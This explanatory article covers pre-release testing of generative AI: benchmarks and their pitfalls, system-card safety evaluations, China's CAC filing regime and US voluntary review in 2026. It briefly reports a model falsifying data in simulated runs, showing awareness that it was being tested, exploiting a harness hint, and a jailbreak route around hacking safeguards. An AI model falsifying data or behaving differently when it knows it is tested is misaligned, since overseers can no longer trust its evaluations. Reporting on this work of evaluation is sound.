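# Testing generative AI before release, and finding out which model performs best

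## What testing before release involves, and the two questions it answers

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, computer code, pictures or other material in answer to a request. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models by having a computer adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a very large set of examples. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, people have to test a new model to find out what it can do. Pre-release testing is testing done before the public can use the model, by the developer or by someone else.

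In safety testing, testers check whether a model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems. In performance comparison, they find out which model does a given job best, such as fixing a bug or producing a realistic picture. The answer to one question is a poor guide to the other. A model may be harmless only because it can't do much, and a model that is excellent at programming may be safe to sell only with heavy restrictions.

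Sometimes a single score bears on both questions, and then it reads in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The score appears in the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, in the same set of tables as the coding and mathematics results, as an achievement. It appears again in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), among the evidence that the model crosses the company's "Critical" line for cyber risk. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, abilities and limits at release.)

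### One model from training to launch

Astra is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model about as capable as the strongest that exist at the time. Its system card makes the steps that led to its release fairly easy to follow.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and test those. OpenAI required its model Astra to pass a set of alignment evaluations before any internal use. These evaluations check whether a model stays within the limits that people set for it. After a period of restricted use, OpenAI opened the model more widely to its staff for coding.

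The company also measured Astra against danger thresholds in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. Much of this was benchmark work, but in one exercise experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser, but no hints, and told it to find a way in. After 29 hours it had a working attack, though against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI research.

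Outside organisations also tested pre-release copies. Red teams, people who attack a system to find its weak points, tried to get round the safeguards. The safeguards include the model's trained refusals, separate programs that block dangerous answers, and bans on suspect accounts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged the protections good enough for a public launch.

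OpenAI released Astra in stages. It had already delayed the release earlier in the year because of the model's cyber abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). On 3 September a limited set of organisations got access. Paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, and vetted security teams were to get a less restricted version some weeks later. OpenAI kept changing the system card after that, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set the test up wrongly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows risk assessment to continue after a model is on the market.

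Performance comparison mostly comes at the end of this sequence. The developer publishes its own table of results on launch day, and outsiders check it later if they can. A few outsiders get access before launch. The launch announcement quotes several business customers and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark. But The Next Web noted the day after launch that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's numbers.

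### Why the tested model may differ from the product

"The model" in a results table can refer to any of several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two models that share one set of weights. Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which are relaxed in Mythos for vetted customers. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and its outside evaluators may receive different versions from the one released. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found a substantial gap in ability between the early copy of Mythos Preview it first tested and the final version.

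Safety testers have a good reason to switch safeguards off, because refusals can hide what a model knows. On one set of questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to be cautious, the score rose to 90%, above the baseline.

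For a buyer, by contrast, the version with safeguards matters, because that is the one the buyer gets. Astra's perfect ExploitBench score came from a version without production safeguards. In a separate test of writing demonstration attacks, the ordinary product completed 2.4% of the tasks, and the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. Safeguards can also hinder harmless work. The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

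Outside testers had a worse version of this problem in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which redirects risky requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Several independent organisations said they could not fully evaluate it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On one programming benchmark the fallback rate was 100%, so any score at least partly measured Opus 4.8.

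Scores also depend on a model's settings. Many models let the user choose a reasoning effort, which is roughly how long the model works on a problem before answering, and more effort takes more time and money. The scores in OpenAI's launch tables are the best achieved at any effort, and they come from a research environment or the developers' interface, where instructions and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT. One row of the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model at extra-high effort with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. According to a note in another row, each company's score comes from a different set of tasks, so a reader can probably learn little by comparing them.

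### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model attempts the tasks within a harness, which consists of the software, tools, instructions and limits for the test. In ExploitBench, the tasks are 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the harness supplies the source code, a short description, the repair and some debugging tools, and the model gets five attempts. The scoring rule gives full marks if any attempt ends in a complete attack. Otherwise, it gives part marks for each different step towards a complete attack that the model managed across the five attempts.

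Each part can go wrong separately. In a protein test, OpenAI asked models to pick which of five candidates would bind to a target, without telling them that only one was ever correct. Some early versions of the model worked this out because a setting in the harness had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has since retired the test.

The scoring rule can decide which model wins. HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, tends to favor longer answers because they have more chances to mention something on the marking sheet. On raw marks, GPT-5.6 Sol beats its successor, GPT-6 Sol, by 64.1 to 59.5. After OpenAI's correction for length, GPT-6 Sol leads by 60.8 to 60.5. Which model is better depends on whether the person reading the answer values brevity.

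Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a teacher posts a ten-question arithmetic quiz online with the answers, and a model trained on that page gets all ten right. The teacher then changes the numbers, keeping the difficulty the same, and the model gets six right. The second score is a better measure of the model's arithmetic.

Astra failed to exploit a 2023 flaw that OpenAI had given it, but then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and broke in through that. OpenAI accepts that such recall may have inflated Astra's 100% score, and built a new test from flaws that came to light after Astra's training data ended. On that test, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The new test measures success differently, so the drop from 100% to 39% does not show how much recall inflated the first score. Astra's large lead over Sol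 on the new test is the more useful result.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If five models take a 50-question quiz whose answer key has two mistakes, and all score 47 or 48, one of them may be far better than the others at harder problems, but this quiz can't show it. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is nearly saturated. All six models in OpenAI's launch table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it.

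Scores are also subject to sampling error, because a benchmark contains only a small sample of the questions someone could ask. If a model would answer 70% of all those questions correctly, its score on a 100-question test will usually fall between 61% and 79%. With 400 questions, the range narrows to about 4.5 points either side of 70%. Careful testers therefore report a range with each score, most often a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole test many times, about 95 in 100 of these ranges would contain the true figure. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 refused 57% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks (range 52% to 62%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (range 54% to 64%). These results don't show which model is more resistant. Averaging many benchmarks into a composite index reduces some of this noise but doesn't correct for contamination that the benchmarks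 share.

### Who does the testing, and with what access

The developer does most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, states that it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Public institutes also test models, as do commercial firms and non-profits that specialise in evaluation. Academics write many of the benchmarks, and members of the public vote on websites for the better of two answers. An independent evaluator is a tester outside the developer with no financial interest in the result. A firm that sells testing to developers may not qualify, because it depends on them for business.

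What a tester can find out depends heavily on access. The least useful arrangement is to have no access before release and test the commercial product afterwards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that the product's safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, and that usage limits may keep the sample too small. With black-box access, the tester can send requests to an unreleased model and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some deeper access, such as the ability to train the model a little more on examples the tester chooses. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal calculations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to things like the training data and the developer's own test results.

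The outside testers in Astra's system card had quite different arrangements:

| Tester | Subject | Version or access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Attacks beyond the permitted scope; how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning | Simulated settings; too little time to finish the monitoring tests |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final copy for three days |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, laboratory design tasks, refusals | Copies with and without safeguards |
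| Irregular | Breaking into software and hardware | Sealed environments with no public internet |
| Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Copy with safeguards on |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Ways round the safeguards | Grey-box: feedback on which safeguard blocked an attempt |

All of them were looking for danger. None was there to find out whether Astra writes better code than its rivals.

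Outside testing on this scale grew out of promises that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made to the White House in July 2023. They said they would have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts, but there was no penalty for breaking the promise. That November, around an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to do such testing. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works through agreements with developers. The two have had some of the deeper access so far, but outsiders' access in general is still up to the developer, as *Frontier AI Auditing* observes.

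Developers also limit testers' time. Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, it saw Astra falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not read much into this apparent improvement, because the testing was so short and because, at the highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in about half of the samples. Its good behaviour might therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

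New models come out so often that there is little time for slower testing. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and followed it with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, after another 69 days. Astra came out two days after Fable 5.1, and OpenAI added two smaller GPT-6 models less than three weeks later. A university group that began a three-month study of Fable 5 or 5.1 on the model's launch day would have finished after its successor came out.

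## China: filing and a security assessment before a public launch

In China, a company must show a chatbot or image generator to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before opening it to the general public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly choose which outsiders see an unreleased model. The Chinese rule dates from 2023. It is the longest-running large system that requires assessment before launch, so it provides the best available evidence on whether such a requirement can work at scale.

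### Which services need a filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, pictures, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. A laboratory may therefore train a very capable model and use it in-house without filing anything under these rules. By contrast, OpenAI's policy for Astra required some tests before internal use.

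Public services need a security assessment and a filing only if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The Measures don't define the phrase, so in practice the CAC decides which services it covers. In 2024, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the phrase covers all the usual chatbots and image generators, and may extend to some products meant only for business customers.

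The text of the Measures does not make approval a condition of launch. It refers companies to an older registry for recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what people see in a feed, where a company files within ten working days after its service starts. The CAC turned this into a check before launch by withholding its acceptance until it was satisfied with the model. Scholars have disagreed about whether the result amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had seen many firms merely register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan thought the regulators were running something closer to a licensing system. Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan on public products. The older algorithm registration still exists alongside the new one and is largely a formality.

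A provider that breaks the rules faces warnings, orders to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. The CAC can also have other agencies block foreign services. App stores handle some of the enforcement. Xie and Zhao (2023) recount in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT two weeks before the Measures took effect. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits that earlier rules on synthetic media required.

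### From the company's own tests to a filing number

The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the steps. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC, then assesses its service in-house. It then submits a security assessment report with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

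It also gives officials test accounts with and without the extra content filters, so they can judge the model separately from its filters.

Provincial officials read the documents and test the service. If they find problems, the company changes the documents or the model and submits again. Once the officials are satisfied, they send the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does a technical review. If the company fails at this stage, it has to file again from the start. If it passes, it gets a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to a public list.

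An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs no security assessment report. It goes through a lighter process, called registration, with the local office. Many businesses may not realise that they need to register. *企业AI备案了吗？* (Zhu and Lü, 2026) warns that companies adding a model to customer service or staff training often give too little thought to whether they can simply launch.

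The CAC has not published an account of what its officials test. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that they only forward the documents. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies. The process can take several rounds, and the company retrains its model between them. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises 2024 Financial Times reporting, says that officials asked each model a series of questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. The officials also examined training data and safety procedures.

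### The pass marks

For its own tests, a company can follow GB/T 45654-2025, a detailed national standard in force since 1 November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the standard is titled, succeeds TC260-003, a technical document from the national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). Some of the companies that take the test helped to draft the new standard, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

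The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, headed "socialist core values", includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The second is discrimination. The other three are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's health, privacy or reputation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions across all 31 risks and updates them at least once a month. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not.

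| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and by software | 1,000 questions for each method | At least 90% acceptable |
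| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The test questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model has to answer nearly all of the questions.

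The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any further processing. A public service also has filters, with a list of at least 10,000 keywords, so the safety test is less lenient than the mark suggests. The marks differ in status, because only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text, and the rest are in an appendix of reference methods. The "T" in GB/T means that the whole standard is recommended, not compulsory. But its stated purpose is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing number.

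### What a pass shows

If a company tests 1,000 answers and exactly 900 are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. A model whose true rate is 88% would reach the 90% pass mark only about 3% of the time, and one at 89% about 17% of the time. So one test of this size is enough to catch a model clearly below the mark. But the published procedure sets no limit on attempts, and given four fresh samples, the 89% model has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once with no improvement.

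The standard also has no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model can pass overall while failing every question on one of them. If 50 of the 2,000 questions are about promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gave an unacceptable answer to every one would use up only a quarter of the 100 failures it is allowed.

Rare failures are harder still to detect. A model that wrongly answers 1% of the questions it should refuse has about a 5% chance of answering none of them in a test of 300, and it will almost always meet the 95% threshold. On a service with millions of users, that error rate may produce a great many wrong answers. The training data sample gives a more precise estimate, to within about 0.6 percentage points at the 96% threshold, but 4% of a billion items is still 40 million.

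These calculations cover only the company's own questions, which may be easier than what users ask. One training method in the standard is to collect questions that make the model misbehave, use them to improve the model, and then test it again. The company doesn't have to keep those questions separate from the ones that decide whether it passes. The model may therefore learn to handle the test questions without becoming safer on others, which is similar to the contamination problem with benchmarks. The monthly updates help somewhat, and the officials' own questions probably help more because the company hasn't seen them.

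### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives a total of 302 filings at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 at the end of 2025. The total therefore grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 added in all of 2025.

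So a requirement to test before launch can operate at scale, and it hasn't stopped Chinese companies from launching services. It is harder to judge how thorough the review has remained. In 2024, when the total was 190, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up. The total has since grown more than sixfold, and the CAC hasn't published how much testing each service gets or any failures. Another lawyer pointed out to Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again.

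Beijing says it has cut its average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city accounts for roughly 30% of filed models. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, quoted by The Decoder in 2024, also said the process took months.

Two months is a long time for a frontier developer, and a review of that length for every version would take up most of the gap between Anthropic's recent releases. The Chinese system seems to avoid this problem by reviewing most updates lightly or not at all. Under the standard, a company repeats its in-house assessment after an important update. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to just one of more than 1,100 existing filings. The model behind a filing number may therefore be much newer than the one officials tested. Translators of the Standardization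 Administration of China's text at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that its stricter measures were enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so fast.

On 9 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a single website for filings on generative AI, algorithms and synthetic media, which it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Models that run on the phone itself also began to appear among the filings that year, with seven in July and August and three in September and October. New rules on services that imitate a human companion came into force in July, and the first such service has since filed.

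Enforcement after launch also grew. By July, a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Fewer than 2,000 services and applications had filed or registered by the end of August, so most of the offenders had presumably done neither, and a check before launch does little about products whose makers never apply.

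### How much of it is about safety

Critics see the system mainly as censorship. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the standard covers safety for ordinary users but gives priority to the political security of the regime. Political content is a minority of the test the standard sets out. Three of the 31 risks are plainly about the state (subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism), and a company needs only 50 questions on each, or 150 out of 2,000. Vaguer items such as "false and harmful information" can be political too. The officials' own tests seem to focus more on political content, judging by the Financial Times' reporting and by Bit Wise's sources, who all expected content control to be the top priority.

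There is a fair case that the standard contains real safety content. Even the China Media Project accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones. Regulators anywhere would worry about discrimination, privacy and harm to users' mental health. A company must also check its model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), watch for malicious instructions in users' input, and let parents limit how long children spend on the service.

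But the filing standard is mostly consumer protection. Its 31 risks don't include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system, dangers that take up much of Astra's system card. A company can therefore pass every test in the table above without anyone measuring whether its model could help a terrorist with biology. Chinese officials do know about such dangers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but is not part of the filing standard.

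The stronger argument for the system is that Chinese officials can already examine AI services before their public launch and hold them back, and could use both powers to test for dangerous abilities. Bit Wise suggests that such a licensing system might one day help to govern frontier risks. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, sees a similar institutional pattern in the voluntary American review, though with very different aims, and warns that safety reviews can gradually become licensing. The Chinese case gives some support to both views, since officials could use their power to block dangerous models but already use it to block models that give politically unacceptable answers about Xi Jinping.

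The filings are of little use for choosing between models, because the CAC publishes a list of services without scores. A model that barely reached 90% looks the same as one that scored 99%. Such records do have other uses. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, for example, uses the CAC's algorithm registrations to map the country's AI industry. Users can also identify the model behind a live application, which has to display the filed model's name and number. To find out how good that model is, they have to look elsewhere, for instance at the tests that the American CAISI has run on Chinese models.

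## The United States in 2026: a voluntary review and two restricted releases

American federal law does not require developers to have their models tested before release. On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that made AI companies submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to switch off its two best models and got OpenAI to limit a launch to customers that officials had cleared. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. Since August the government has had a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, but it has chosen not to publish the framework.

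### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the model-testing office within the standards agency NIST, sees unreleased models only because developers agree to show them. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to MeriTalk, it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the expansion as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

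Under these agreements, the government can evaluate a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. Developers often supply copies with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified facilities. CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not say how many were done before release or what it found. CAISI therefore has considerable testing experience, but the count doesn't show whether its tests have ever changed a launch.

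NIST hopes the agreements will lead to "voluntary product improvements", and it describes no power for CAISI to delay a release. The office has since been renamed CAISSI, in line with a Trump order that renames AI "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit still depends on voluntary agreements. The office leads the unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

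### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it is about defending government and other important computer systems. Section 3, on new models, gave several departments 60 days to set up a test and a review procedure.

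The test is a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which in practice means a model's ability to hack. A model that scores above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only consulted. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

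The review framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether it covers a model they are developing. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe them as the time before general release. Thirty days is over a third of the 84 days between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although a developer can continue its own tests during the 30 days.

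Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for developing or releasing a model. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing system, but the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Another part of the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws untouched, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

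### Anthropic's models: switched off three days after launch

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, usually to keep it from other countries. This one barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Mythos 5 was a related model with fewer safeguards and more restricted access. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, but kept its older models available.

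The directive cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told the company orally about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor, known flaws, which other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without anyone bypassing safeguards. The company also argued that no developer can make its safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all launches of frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has given outsiders little evidence to compare with the company's account.

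A ban on foreigners was an odd remedy for weak safeguards, because an American criminal could get around them just as easily. As written, the ban also covered foreign staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, as had the US government. Anthropic had therefore cooperated in roughly the way the June order describes, but this did not protect it from a recall.

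Many people suspected another motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it is fighting in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of security policy. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by spending months describing its product as a munition. These explanations could all be partly true, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each one mattered.

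The government relaxed the ban in stages. In late June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to lift the controls to Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

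Anthropic also publicly promised to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about how serious a safeguard failure was.

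Anthropic announced that the restored Fable 5 would now pass some routine work, including coding and debugging, to the weaker Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026). A customer who had chosen Fable for its programming scores in its first three days might reasonably have wanted to test it again in July.

### GPT-5.6: a launch for approved customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. It had planned an open launch, but two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked it to limit the release. OpenAI instead gave access to only about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

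The government cited security and wanted time to test the model before more people could use it. The framework required by the June order did not exist yet, so officials improvised. OpenAI sent them the names of customers, and they responded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that access was being approved "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The company had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected such strict limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

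OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and said that this sort of process should not become the long-term default. Altman told employees that going along with the request was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reported. With Anthropic's models still offline, this was probably a sound judgement, whatever the legal status of the request.

OpenAI's own tests had put GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. In trials on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. Officials may have had a lower threshold than OpenAI or wanted to check for themselves. They had told OpenAI that they would support a broad launch if the extra testing raised no concerns. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had lifted the restrictions. A White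 House official objected to the idea that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that the company did not need one.

### The August framework, and releases since

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed a larger group of invited companies. The order makes the hacking benchmark classified, but the framework is unclassified. An official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified.

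Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials want to see a near-final version, which is sensible because early copies can differ considerably from the product that goes on sale. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that limits employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

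The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A check before release arguably matters most for these models, because nobody can recall the weights once other people have copies. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable, but it could not have done the same with an open model. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies that they were considering whether to include open models.

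Keeping the framework private causes trouble for companies that weren't invited. Semafor reported that some may stay out of the review because they don't know what it involves. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large firms benefit because only they have read the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote on X that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that people in the industry were still asking whom to contact, who would have access to their models and which models counted. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

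The best-documented review since then is of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. In an interview the day before the release, Altman called the review a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the government had not asked the company to change anything. The Next Web (2026) found this less reassuring than Brockman intended, because the release did not need officials' approval. Later in September, technology executives went to the White House to sign a separate voluntary framework for regulating themselves, according to Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026).

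### Whether this is licensing in all but name

Critics with quite different politics have described the American system as licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school had already used the phrase "backdoor licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. It argues that the administration's steps together let the president decide which models come out, when, and who gets them first, even though no single step created a licence. The government answers that participation is voluntary and nobody needs permission.

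In a licensing system, it is illegal to go ahead without permission, and an authority can refuse to give it. The government treated the three releases of 2026 quite differently:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Legal order after launch | Request before launch | Voluntary review before launch |
| First users allowed | None, then over 100 US organisations | About 20 approved companies | A limited set of organisations |
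| Wait for general access | 19 days | About 12 days | A few days, as planned |
| OpenAI's cyber rating | Not applicable | Below Critical | Critical |

The government is mostly right about the law. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a permit, and the directive that followed restricted who could use the model. OpenAI could have refused the June request without breaking any rule that either side has made public. Most developers have never had to deal with the review.

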